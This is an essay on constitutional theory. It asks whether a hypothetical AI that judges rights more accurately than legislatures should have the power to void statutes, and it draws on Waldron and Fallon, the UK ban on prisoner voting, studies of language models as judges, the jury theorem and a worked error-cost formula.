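# Should an AI that judges rights more accurately be able to override legislatures? Outcome-based and process-based arguments

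## The power in question and the two kinds of reason

Judicial review of legislation is the power of courts to decide whether a statute is compatible with a constitution or a bill of rights. In many countries, most famously the United States, a court that finds a violation can void the statute. American judges used the power against racial segregation in the 1950s. Between 1880 and 1935 they used it to strike down some 170 labour statutes, and defenders of judicial review now tend to count those rulings among its bad results.

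Legal systems differ in what happens after a court finds that a statute violates rights. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) distinguishes strong review from weak review. Under strong review, judges may decline to apply a statute or may change its effect, and later courts follow them, so the statute becomes a dead letter. Some European courts can remove it from the statute book. Under weak review, judges scrutinise statutes in the same way but must still apply them, and the legislature keeps the last word. A reviewer that voids a statute overrides the legislature. If the legislature then reverses the reviewer, that is legislative re-enactment, which an ordinary majority cannot achieve under strong review.

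The standard worry about strong review is what the American constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel called the counter-majoritarian difficulty. Bickel wrote that when the Supreme Court declares a statute unconstitutional, it thwarts the will of the representatives of people who are alive now. He knew that legislatures reflect the popular will imperfectly, but he thought their imperfections did not change this basic fact. He called judicial review "a deviant institution in the American democracy".

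### Reasons about outcomes and reasons about process

Bickel's difficulty is about who decides, while defences of judicial review are mostly about how good the decisions are, so the two sides can argue at length without addressing each other's point. In his article, Waldron distinguishes between outcome-related and process-related reasons. An outcome-related reason favours a decision procedure because it is more likely to reach the right result. A process-related reason counts for or against a procedure regardless of its results.

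Waldron illustrates process-related reasons with a parent and child on a bus. The parent, not another passenger, should decide whether to discipline the child. One can think so without any opinion on whether the child deserves it, and even while believing that the passenger would make the better decision. In politics, the most familiar reasons of this kind rest on political equality and the right to vote. Another rests on national self-determination, since a society has some claim to settle its disputes about rights within its own political system rather than have a neighbouring government or a former colonial power settle them.

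Outcome-related reasons need careful wording, because an opponent of abortion, for example, will not accept a procedure on the ground that it tends to produce pro-choice rulings. Waldron therefore prefers a more modest version: choose the procedure most likely to find the correct answer about rights, without saying in advance what that answer is. He similarly rejects the rule that a legislature's decision should stand unless it violates rights, since people disagree about when it does, and that disagreement is why a society needs a procedure. The philosopher Joseph Raz has argued that outcome-related reasons are the only ones worth considering here. If he is right, most of the difficulty about a reviewing machine disappears, but Waldron thinks Raz's view is dogmatic.

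Waldron's own case against strong review is conditional. It applies to a society that meets four assumptions:

1. The legislature is in reasonably good working order. Citizens elect it by universal adult suffrage, and its members debate bills seriously, with committees and several stages of voting. Waldron does not assume that its laws are just. Some are and some are not.
2. The courts are in reasonably good working order too. Judges are independent and mostly unelected, and they rule on claims that particular litigants bring.
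3. Most citizens and officials have a real commitment to individual and minority rights, and the society has a bill of rights.
4. People who share that commitment still disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what it requires.

If one of these four assumptions fails, Waldron accepts that judicial review may be a suitable remedy. Granting all four makes the case for a reviewing AI harder, because nobody can then defend it as protection against a corrupt parliament or a public that does not care about minorities.

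The reasonable disagreement in the fourth assumption extends to central cases. For example, two people can both value free speech highly and differ over whether the law may restrict racist hate speech. Waldron adds that this disagreement does not imply relativism, because there may well be a truth about rights, provided it is not so evident that nobody could reasonably deny it. A proposal that rests on accuracy depends on this possibility, because without a truth about rights a machine would have nothing to be accurate about.

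### The proposal

Suppose a society of this kind considers giving the power of review to an AI. The AI could void any statute it finds to be in violation of the bill of rights, and no ordinary majority could reverse its decision. This is strong review with an AI in place of the judges. The legislature could still pass a different statute on the same subject, which the AI would also review. The country could presumably still amend its bill of rights by whatever special procedure its constitution requires.

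Suppose also that the AI is correct more often than any legislature or court about whether a statute violates a right that people really have, though it still makes mistakes. Whether any system could fit this description, and how anyone would know, are separate, hard questions.

Assuming that the AI judges rights more accurately than legislatures is useful because it removes the easy objection that the AI would make more mistakes. That objection may be sound today, but it would no longer hold if the AI improved enough. Anyone who would still oppose the override power then must have another reason, which is worth identifying.

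Assuming that the AI judges rights more accurately also forces a comparison between outcome-related and process-related reasons, which the existing debate has mostly been able to avoid. Waldron likens weighing the two to shopping for the fastest car at the lowest price. He avoids the problem by arguing that outcome-related reasons do not clearly favour courts over legislatures, so the process-related reasons, which he thinks count heavily against judicial review, can settle the matter. Richard Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, defends judicial review, but he too concedes, for the sake of argument, that courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights correctly. He bases his defence on which kinds of error matter most. On Fallon's reading, Waldron allows that the process objection might give way if courts were likely to do better. Because the AI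 is assumed to do better, neither writer's way of avoiding the comparison is available.

### The British ban on voting by prisoners

Section 3 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 bars convicted prisoners in the United Kingdom from voting. Prisoners awaiting trial keep the vote, as do people jailed for contempt of court or for failing to pay a fine. John Hirst, who was serving a life sentence for manslaughter, challenged the ban. He lost in the British courts and went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which rules on complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the court's summary, *ECtHR Case-Law Hirst v. the UK* (2005), he won by 12 votes to five in October 2005, and the ban applied to some 48,000 other prisoners.

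The full judgment is on BAILII, a public database of case law. The judges held that voting is a right and not a privilege, and that a state may not automatically disenfranchise people just because their voting might offend public opinion. They accepted that the ban had legitimate aims, including the punishment of crime and respect for the law, and that states have a wide "margin of appreciation", meaning latitude to arrange their own elections, but they objected to the means. The European Court of Human Rights later summarised the objection in *Hora v. the United Kingdom* (2025), describing section 3 as a "blunt instrument" that applied to every convicted prisoner regardless of the offence or the length of the sentence. The British government had argued that only serious crimes lead to prison, that the bar ends on release, and that Hirst would have lost his vote even under a much narrower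 ban.

The ruling bound the United Kingdom under treaty law, but it did not void section 3, and British judges could not void it either. In 2007 a Scottish court declared the section incompatible with the Convention, which is the most British courts can do against a statute, but the ban stayed in force. In December 2010 ministers told Parliament that compliance was a legal obligation. They proposed to keep an automatic ban only for prisoners sentenced to four years or more.

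On 10 February 2011, two backbench members of the House of Commons, the Conservative David Davis and Labour's Jack Straw, moved a debate on a motion to keep the ban (UK Parliament, *MPs debate voting by prisoners*, 2011). Davis opened by separating the question of whether it is right to give prisoners the vote from the question of who should decide, the Strasbourg court or the House on behalf of the British people (House of Commons, 2011). One member complained that he did not know how to cast a single vote on a motion that covered both questions.

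On his first question, the ban itself, Davis argued that people who commit serious crimes have broken their contract with society, and that they recover the vote when they leave prison. On his second question, about procedure, he gave an outcome-related reason to distrust the Strasbourg judges, that many had little experience in court, and a process-related reason, that the decision belonged to the House. The House passed the non-binding motion by 234 votes to 22. Channel 4 News reported in *MPs vote to keep ban on prisoners voting* that both front benches had instructions to abstain, so the figures overstate how united Parliament was. A joint committee of both Houses recommended in 2013 that prisoners serving 12 months or less should have the vote, but the government never introduced a bill to do this.

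The case ended through administrative changes. In 2017 ministers proposed guidance allowing prisoners to vote while out on temporary licence, which they expected to affect up to 100 people at any one time. They also proposed to make clear that prisoners released early under a home curfew could vote, and to have courts' committal papers tell offenders that they would lose the vote. The Committee of Ministers, the government representatives who supervise compliance with Strasbourg judgments, accepted these changes and closed the case in December 2018 (Committee of Ministers, *Execution of the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights*, 2018). Elizabeth Adams (2019), in *Prisoners' Voting Rights*, called the changes inadequate and objected that they had bypassed Parliament. In 2020 Scotland gave prisoners serving up to 12 months the vote in its own elections, but Parliament left section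 3 unchanged for general elections.

In September 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the ban again, in the case of Michael Hora, who was serving an indeterminate sentence for rape and sexual assault. The judges considered section 3 only as it affected Hora, not in the abstract, and found unanimously that it had not violated his rights. They left open whether it violates the rights of someone serving a few weeks for shoplifting.

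The dispute over prisoner voting is a good example of reasonable disagreement. When the UK Supreme Court heard a related case in 2013, Lord Mance described "deep philosophical differences of view between rational people". Lord Clarke saw much force in the Strasbourg view, because someone imprisoned for 14 days could lose a say in who governs for the next five years. Lord Sumption thought the ban was well within a legislature's discretion and followed Strasbourg only because its case law was settled. He noted that at least 18 European countries had no restriction on voting by prisoners, while others, including Estonia and Hungary, barred every convicted prisoner.

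### Had an AI ruled

Suppose that a reviewing AI had examined section 3 in 2005 and found a violation. An accurate AI might not have found one, but that outcome tests Parliament's claim. The section would have been void from that day. Convicted prisoners could have voted in the general elections of 2010, 2015 and 2017, which were in fact held under the ban while the Committee of Ministers was still pressing for a remedy. The vote of 234 to 22 would have had no legal or practical effect, and there would have been no compromise over guidance to prisons.

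Parliament could have answered with a narrower ban, such as the four-year rule of 2010, and waited for the AI to rule on it. In the meantime, prisoners like Hora would have had the vote, although the court later found that excluding him violated no right. Voiding a whole section is also a blunt remedy. The Scottish judges of 2007 had considered the alternative of reading a narrower ban into the section themselves, but refused because they would have been legislating.

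The arguments in the Commons would have changed as well. Members would no longer have complained about the judges' competence, and a member who believed the machine was accurate would have had some reason to doubt his own opinion of the ban. The complaint about foreign interference would have been weaker if the AI had been part of Britain's own constitution. None of this would have affected Davis's claim that the House should decide.

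That claim is awkward in this example because the people with most at stake had no vote for the House that was deciding. The Strasbourg judges observed in *Hirst* that any departure from universal suffrage risks undermining the democratic validity of the legislature. Waldron assumes only that institutions are in reasonably good order, so his assumptions arguably still cover this case. But a defender of the AI could reply to Davis that this override would have given more people a share in the decision.

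A legislator voting on such a proposal would first need to know whether the AI really is more accurate, because without that accuracy there is little to recommend it. If it is, the legislator would next ask which errors it would prevent, since letting a bad statute stand and striking down a harmless one may not be equally serious. Another question is whether a correct override takes anything from democracy. If it does, the legislator has to work out what citizens can claim from the procedure itself, and which of those claims, originally made against judges, also hold against a machine. The legislator can then weigh the claims that hold against the gain in accuracy. The last question is how much power the balance would justify, which could be much less than the power to override.

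## Testing the claim that the AI is more accurate about rights

Calling an AI accurate about rights could mean any of three things. The AI may predict court rulings well. It may apply legal texts and precedents consistently, so that similar cases get the same result. Or it may correctly judge whether a statute violates the moral rights of the people it affects.

An AI can predict court rulings or apply precedent consistently without finding out whether a law wrongs anyone, as the British ban on voting by prisoners shows. An AI that was good at prediction would have forecast John Hirst's 2005 victory against the ban at the European Court of Human Rights. An AI that applied precedent consistently would afterwards have ruled the same way for every prisoner in his position.

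On the outcome-based view, only accuracy about moral rights supports an override. An AI that perfectly predicts court rulings would repeat the courts' mistakes. If it had predicted the rulings of American judges from 1880 to 1935, it would have struck down the same labour statutes they did. If courts judge rights better than legislatures do, such an AI would too, but it would improve on the courts only in speed and cost. Consistency is also valuable because people can plan around predictable rulings, but a judge who consistently applies a bad precedent still reaches the wrong result each time.

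Legal skill may even make it harder to judge rights accurately. In *Judges as moral reasoners*, Waldron (2009) suggests that judges may be no better than others at moral questions about rights, because the legalistic setting of a court sometimes makes the moral question harder to identify. A legislature can consider every issue and opinion that bears on a decision, while a court artificially limits them. An AI that learned to reason from judicial opinions might well have the same problem.

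### What the experiments measure

Nearly all the experimental evidence on AI and legal judgment is about prediction or consistency. It comes from tests of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the federal judges. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, following precedent and disregarding sympathy, as students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several kinds of prompt to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

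In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described a further experiment, on choice of law (which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute). According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner was not sure that this result counted in the AI models' favour. He said that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The law school's account gives no figures and does not name the models.

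Choice-of-law rules determine the correct answer, so it makes sense to count mistakes there. In the war crimes case, it is less clear who made the mistake. A judge who is lenient towards a likeable defendant may be biased, or may have noticed something morally relevant that the precedent left out. The experiment measures what changes the decisions, so it cannot settle which decisions were right.

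AI judges also look less consistent when cases are hard and advocates argue both sides. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty AI judge set-ups, some using the same models as the advocates, then decided the cases in about 24,000 trials. Each advocate argued each side equally often, so a judge that ignored the quality of advocacy would have found for each advocate about half the time on average. The stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

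Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order in which the parties and their arguments appeared, which should make no legal difference. The winner changed in 11% of trials for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and 16% to 18% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It changed in 58% for GPT-5-nano, a small model, on its lowest reasoning setting. These were the newest models in the study, from late 2025 or early 2026, and their successors may well be more consistent.

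The same data give a rough idea of how well such models predict courts in hard cases. Nearly all the models clearly preferred one party in more than half of the 15 appeals. When the largest commercial models had a clear preference, it matched the party that had won in court only 36% to 55% of the time. This is weak evidence because there were only 15 appeals, but it gives no sign that the models could predict which side of a divided court would prevail.

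Models do better at matching ordinary people's judgments. Legal rules often depend on what is "reasonable", and *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) examined whether AI can predict how ordinary people judge this. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and colleagues, 2026) put 25 questions about reasonableness to 500 people and to 26 models from six companies. Some of the questions concern rights directly, such as how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removal, or how many weeks the police may track a suspect's car without a warrant. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones, but they varied less and were more favourable to governments and corporations. They were also closest to the answers of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these findings initial. If they hold up, they matter for an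 AI that reviews statutes, because the government is usually on one side of those disputes.

Language models have been weak at writing judgments. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, on the qualifying exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. All three did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge but failed the part that required them to write a judgment. The models date from early to mid-2025, and public procurement is very different from human rights, but in both fields deciding a case takes more than knowing the rules.

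### Where the moral choices go

Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, argue that an AI cannot interpret a constitution without making moral choices, though some people hope it could. They propose a "law of conservation of judgment", which holds that moral judgment removed from one stage of interpretation reappears at another. It may reappear in the wording of the question, the training of the model, the choice of model, or the decision to use an AI at all.

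In 2024 Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide two questions that had recently come before the US Supreme Court. One was whether all bans on elective abortion before fetal viability are unconstitutional. The other was whether to overrule a precedent that let universities consider race in admissions. They used four prompts for each question. One named no method of interpretation, one asked for the approach of the liberal justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, and two asked for originalism, the view that the constitution means what its words meant to the public that adopted it. One of the originalist prompts described that view briefly and the other described it at length.

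Both models gave the same answer to all eight prompts, but the answers depended on the prompt. With no method named, both found the abortion bans unconstitutional. With the short description of originalism, both upheld them. The long description added that original meaning is often indeterminate, and that it settles a question only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have understood the words that way. With that addition, both models again found the bans unconstitutional. The legal scholar whose work inspired the threshold had suggested a figure somewhere between 60% and 90%. (On admissions, the article's table and text disagree about what the long description produced.)

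The abortion answers also show that an answer can be accurate in one of the three senses but not in another. When the prompt named no method, both models followed the precedents in force on 1 June 2022, as instructed. The Supreme Court overruled its abortion precedents weeks later, so the same answers would have been wrong as predictions. Neither result is evidence about whether abortion bans violate a right that people really have.

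Coan and Surden give a smaller example involving the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private houses. They asked the two models whether the governor of Colorado could stay in someone's house without permission. The models gave opposite answers because one applied the literal meaning of "soldier" and the other did not. Both answers were fluent and well reasoned, so a judge who saw only one might not have noticed that the word could be read another way.

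Both models also reversed all eight answers when Coan and Surden added standard counterarguments and asked for a new decision. Coan and Surden call their test a simple illustration, and later models differ a good deal in how often they change their decisions. Suttle and Lillis had models decide a case on the facts alone, then showed them their own decision with an argument for the other side. GPT-5.1 switched in 6% to 11% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10% to 11%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 55% to 66%.

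Coan and Surden's argument defeats the claim that an AI would be neutral, but not the claim that it would be accurate. A supporter can agree that the reviewing AI makes moral judgments and still say that it makes them better than legislators do. The claim of accuracy then has to cover the AI together with its instructions, and changing one paragraph of those instructions can reverse a ruling on abortion. It also has to cover whoever trains the system. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that private interests shape these models, which makes them unreliable even as guides to what words mean.

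### The missing answer key

Measuring how often a decision-maker is right requires knowing the right answers, and there is no agreed list of those for disputed rights. This is a practical problem even for people who are sure that right answers exist.

Waldron (1992) argues in *The Irrelevance of Moral Objectivity* that the existence of moral truth makes no difference to how we should think about judges' moral decisions. Two judges can both believe in moral truth and still disagree, and there is no agreed method for showing which of them has found it. Scientists who disagree about a drug can at least agree on what kind of trial would settle the matter, but people who disagree about whether prisoners should vote have no comparable test. On this argument, an AI that concluded that section 3 violates rights would add one more opinion to the dispute, and Parliament could not tell whether the AI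 was right just from the fact that there is a right answer.

Smith (2004), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Making a Difference*, disputes this. He thinks that whether morality is objective does affect whether judicial review is legitimate, though less dramatically than some philosophers have claimed. The case of an AI reviewer gives some support to his view. If moral truth is independent of what people believe, an AI could in principle be right when everyone else is wrong. If it depends on what the members of a society believe, the AI's job is to work out those beliefs, and evidence that models can predict ordinary people's judgments becomes directly relevant. But a society can also find out what its members believe by asking them, for example through a vote.

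Fallon instead replies that reasonable disagreement does not prove that all decision-makers are equally reliable. Two historians may reasonably disagree about why a war began even though one has read far more of the archives. We can have grounds for trusting that historian more without knowing the answer ourselves. Similarly, a decision-maker who has better information, reasons more carefully and has no stake in the result is probably more reliable about rights.

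I think both points hold, because they answer different questions. Fallon is right that an AI could be more accurate about rights, and that there could be evidence for it. Waldron's argument bears on whether people who lose under the AI's rulings would have to accept that evidence. Someone who thinks the AI ruled wrongly on abortion can reasonably treat that ruling as evidence that the AI is unreliable.

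### Substitutes for an answer key

Supporters of the AI might look for indirect evidence by testing it on questions that later generations have settled. For example, almost everyone now agrees that racial segregation violated rights, so an AI that condemned it would pass. However, current models have learned from texts written after opinion changed, so their training data already includes the answer. A fairer test would train a system only on texts from before, say, 1930, and then ask it about the laws of that time. Success would be impressive, although a system that was merely good at forecasting changes in opinion would pass too. Later generations can also be mistaken, and the laws that prevailed may have partly shaped their opinions.

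Consistency tests are more useful for refuting a claim of accuracy than for supporting it. If a case has one right answer, a system that changes its answer when the order of the arguments is swapped must be wrong in one of the two orders. A reversal rate of 11% therefore implies an average error rate of at least 5.5%, and a rate of 58% implies at least 29%. But a system with no reversals could still be wrong in every case.

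Agreement among several language models would be strong evidence if the models were independent, but they are not fully independent. Patel and colleagues review research which found that different companies' models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, probably partly because they have overlapping training data from the web and similar designs and fine-tuning methods. The agreement between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on all eight of Coan and Surden's prompts is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be.

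Researchers could also test the AI on cases where people agree, such as slavery or torture for entertainment. Failing would disqualify it. But a system that only repeated majority opinion would get a perfect score and still be no help where opinion is divided, which is where the AI would use its power to override legislatures.

Many disputes about rights depend partly on facts, and this is the one part of the task where an AI's answers can be checked. For example, one stated aim of section 3 was respect for the law, and researchers can study whether losing the vote makes prisoners more law-abiding. An AI could build a record of correct factual predictions that its opponents would have to take seriously. That record would not show that the AI was good at deciding how much a prisoner's vote matters.

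Together, these tests could give someone good reason to believe that an AI is more reliable than a legislature. They could not measure its accuracy on disputed rights, and people who reject its moral views would have some reason to discount the tests.

### The jury theorem

There is also a mathematical argument that large groups are accurate, now called the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is greater than one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

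Three voters are enough to see how it works. If each is right 55% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.166. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.408. The majority is therefore right 57.5% of the time. For any odd number of voters *n*, the same reasoning adds up the chances of every result in which more than half are right:

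P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. The result is about 84% with 101 voters and about 99.9% with 1,001.

This is a serious challenge to the claim that the AI is more accurate. An AI that was right 90% of the time would be far more accurate than any of the 1,001 voters but still less accurate than their majority. So evidence that an AI judges rights better than the average legislator, or even the best one, does not show that it judges them better than the legislature as a whole. The theorem also favours legislatures over courts. Nine judges who were each right 55% of the time would reach the right result in only 62% of cases, and each would have to be right about 66% of the time to match the 101 voters.

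However, the result depends heavily on the voters' errors being independent. If all 1,001 voters copy the same newspaper, the majority is right as often as the newspaper. Less extreme cases can be worse. Suppose a shared prejudice or a misleading report leaves each voter right only 45% of the time on half of all questions, while each is right 65% of the time on the other half. Each voter is still right 55% of the time overall.

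| Voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared errors on half the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 57% |
| 101 | 84% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 50% |

When voters share errors, the majority of 1,001 voters is right less often than a single voter. The majority in a large group almost always chooses the answer most people lean towards, whether that answer is right or wrong.

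Legislators' errors are not independent, because legislators belong to parties, follow party instructions and read the same news. Debate makes their errors more alike, although it may also make each legislator more likely to be right. People have most often wanted a reviewer for questions about an unpopular minority, and on these the average legislator may well be right less than half the time. The theorem then implies that a majority vote is less likely to be right than a single legislator. If each of 1,001 independent voters is right 45% of the time, the majority is right less than once in a thousand questions.

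The same problem is worse for an AI. A majority vote among 1,001 copies of one model would remove the random variation between runs, but any error from training would affect every copy. We cannot use the theorem to determine whether the legislature or the AI would be more accurate, because nobody can measure either the 55% accuracy assumed for legislators or the 90% assumed for the AI.

### Signs of a false accuracy claim

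A legislator who has to judge a developer's claim can still look for signs that it is false or empty:

- The evidence consists of exam results or correct predictions of judgments, with no argument that the examiners or judges were right about rights.
- One percentage covers easy and disputed cases together. If everyone agrees about 90% of the test cases, an AI that gets all of those right and guesses on the rest will score about 95%.
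- The developer wrote the reference answers, or another AI did the marking. When Karp and colleagues had AI systems mark the Polish exam, the marks often differed from those of the official examiners.
- The developer reports results for one wording of the question and one order of the arguments.
- The historical cases in the test are famous ones, whose later reputation was part of the training data.
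- Supporters cannot name a case that the AI got wrong. An AI that is right 90% of the time will make about 20 mistakes in reviewing 200 statutes. If nobody can point to any, they may be treating the AI's own answers as the answer key.

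## Counting errors by kind: Fallon's case for a second veto

A score such as "right 90% of the time" doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake a reviewer of statutes can make. Underenforcement means upholding a law that violates rights, and overenforcement means striking down a law that doesn't. Fallon concedes that courts may be no more accurate than legislatures, and rests his defence of judicial review on the claim that underenforcement is usually worse. He is wary of claims that courts know better, because accepting them usually means trusting a small, well-educated and mostly upper-middle-class group of lawyers over everyone else.

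Waldron asks whether legislatures or courts should settle what rights people have, while Fallon asks whether a society should enlist both, so that the government cannot act if either one believes the action would violate a right. The legislature already has one veto, since it can decline to pass a bill, and strong review gives the courts a second. Courts can block a statute, but when legislators reject a bill because they think it would violate a right, courts do not ordinarily override them. A second veto therefore reduces underenforcement of rights and increases overenforcement.

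Fallon compares the second veto to the jury in US federal criminal trials. All twelve jurors must agree to convict, and each must vote to acquit unless the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If accuracy were the only aim, a majority vote on the balance of the evidence would do better. The stricter rules produce more mistakes in total but fewer convictions of innocent people, which most of us consider the worse mistake. Fallon admits that the comparison is imperfect. One dissenting juror cannot block a conviction permanently, because prosecutors can try the defendant again. In a study he cites, however, they did so in only 34% of cases with hung juries. Jurors must also be unanimous to acquit, whereas a court's veto may protect only the people a statute would harm.

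Fallon thinks lawmaking is a closer comparison. The US Constitution requires a majority in each of two chambers and gives the president a veto. This arrangement makes sense if passing a law is presumptively worse than not passing it, largely because laws may violate rights, even if senators are no wiser than members of the House. Waldron favours a second chamber as a check on the failings of the first, so he cannot object to every extra veto. He can still object that voters elect both chambers but not most judges.

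Fallon's argument depends on four premises:

1. Courts have a distinctive perspective, which makes them more likely than legislatures to notice some serious risks to rights, even if they are no better overall.
2. Legislative action is more likely to violate fundamental rights than legislative inaction.
3. Some rights are more important than others and deserve more protection.
4. A society can design judicial review so that the overenforcement it causes has a lower moral cost than the underenforcement it prevents.

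Fallon guesses that all four conditions hold in most Western liberal democracies but does not try to prove it. Judges' distinctive perspective comes partly from hearing cases, whose facts even a careful legislator may not have foreseen, and partly from their training in how people have understood rights in the past. As for the importance of rights, Waldron has argued elsewhere that majority self-government is itself a right. If it is as important as free speech, there is no reason to err in favour of free speech at its expense.

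The premise about moral costs calls for a calculation. Fallon offers no formula for it, but a simple one shows what his argument requires.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a legislature has passed 840 statutes, of which 30 violate rights. Without review there are 30 errors, all of them underenforcement. A court then reviews every statute. It catches 70% of the bad ones, which is 21, and misses nine. It also wrongly strikes down 10% of the 810 good ones, which is 81. Total errors rise from 30 to 90.

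If every error counts equally, the court has made things three times worse. It has prevented 21 rights violations (underenforcements) but added 81 needless overrides (overenforcements), so review is worth having only if one underenforcement is worse than 81 ÷ 21, or about 3.9, overenforcements.

In general, let *B* be the number of bad statutes and *G* the number of good ones. Let *c* be the share of bad statutes that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of good ones that it wrongly strikes down. Let *w* be the number of overenforcements that would be as bad as one underenforcement. The reviewer prevents *cB* underenforcements and causes *fG* overenforcements, so review pays if

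*w* × *c* × *B* > *f* × *G*, or equivalently *w* > (*f* × *G*) / (*c* × *B*)

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the break-even ratio. The same formula applies to an AI. Suppose two AIs each wrongly strike down 2% of the good statutes. One catches 95% of the bad statutes, while the other shares the legislature's blind spots and catches only 40%.

| Reviewer | Violations left standing | Good statutes struck down | Total errors | Break-even ratio |
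|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 30 | – |
| Court | 9 | 81 | 90 | 3.9 |
| Accurate AI | 1.5 | 16.2 | 17.7 | 0.57 |
| AI with the legislature's blind spots | 18 | 16.2 | 34.2 | 1.35 |

Whether the court passes the test depends on *w*. Fallon remarks that most people think it worse to convict one innocent defendant than to free three, five or perhaps nine guilty ones, but not thousands. If the same range applied to statutes, the court would fail the test with *w* at three and pass it with *w* at five.

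There is some reason to think *w* is above one. If Parliament's ban on voting by prisoners violates rights, upholding it would wrongly deny tens of thousands of people the vote. If the ban violates no right, striking it down would deprive the public of a punishment it was entitled to impose, which seems less serious. But errors of the same kind differ greatly in how much harm they do, so *w* can only be an average. Wrongly striking down a limit on working hours could harm far more people than wrongly upholding a minor restriction on leafleting.

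The legal scholar Frank Cross, whom Fallon cites, goes much further than Fallon. He argues that judicial review would be desirable even if courts were typically wrong, because overenforcement is so much better than underenforcement. This is a demanding claim, since under the formula a court that caught only 30% of the bad statutes and struck down 70% of the good ones would have a break-even ratio of 63.

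The catch rates are no easier to measure than *w*. Fallon quotes Frederick Schauer's observation that countries without American-style review, such as Britain and Sweden, tend to give less protection to criminal defendants, irresponsible newspapers and Nazi speakers. People will count the American rulings either as catching violations that other countries missed or as overenforcement, depending on whether they think the defendants, newspapers and speakers have the rights they claim.

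Fallon argues that choosing on process alone, on the grounds that outcome-related reasons are too uncertain to use, could also be a mistake. If review would in fact prevent serious violations, a society that ignores outcomes will suffer those violations anyway.

### What accuracy adds

The case for the accurate AI does not depend on this dispute about *w*. The AI's break-even ratio is below one, so it is worth having even if the two kinds of error are equally bad. The same is true of any reviewer that reduces the total number of errors, because it prevents more underenforcements than it causes overenforcements. Fallon's argument does not require superior accuracy, but it works only for people who accept that underenforcement is worse. An AI that was accurate enough would also satisfy people who do not accept this, at least on outcomes.

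An AI would have to be very accurate, however, to reduce the total number of errors. The example has 27 good statutes for every bad one, so a reviewer must catch bad statutes at more than 27 times the rate at which it strikes down good ones. An AI that was right 90% of the time about both kinds would catch 27 of the 30 violations but wrongly strike down 81 good statutes, raising the total from 30 errors to 84. If it were equally reliable on both kinds, it would have to be right more than 96.4% of the time, which is the share of the legislature's statutes that are good.

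The better the legislature, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If 10% of the 840 statutes were bad, the court's break-even ratio would fall from 3.9 to 1.3. If only 1% were bad, it would rise to about 14. This partly explains why Waldron's assumption of a legislature in good working order matters so much.

A developer should therefore report the two error rates separately. The accurate AI misses 1.5 violations and the AI with the legislature's blind spots misses 18, even though they judge similar shares of the 840 statutes correctly (97.9% and 95.9%).

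### Blind spots in common

The catch rate in the formula covers only violations that the legislature has missed. A reviewer can be good at recognising violations in general but poor at recognising these.

For example, suppose legislators considered 100 bills that would have violated rights. They recognised the problem in 70 and passed the other 30. An AI that tends to miss the same violations as the legislators recognises all 70 but only 12 of the 30 that passed. A court whose errors are unrelated to the legislators' recognises 70% of each group. On a test using all 100 bills, the AI would score 82% and the court 70%. But as a second veto on the 30 bills that passed, the AI would catch 12 violations and the court would catch 21.

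There is reason to expect language models to share the legislature's blind spots, because they learn from text that reflects the opinions of the society around them. Patel and colleagues found a tendency to favour governments, which would make this worse. Low overlap with the legislature's errors can make up for a lower score. The court in the table prevents nine more violations than the AI with blind spots, but it also strikes down about 65 more good statutes. Anyone who thinks an underenforcement is more than 7.2 times as bad as an overenforcement should prefer the court.

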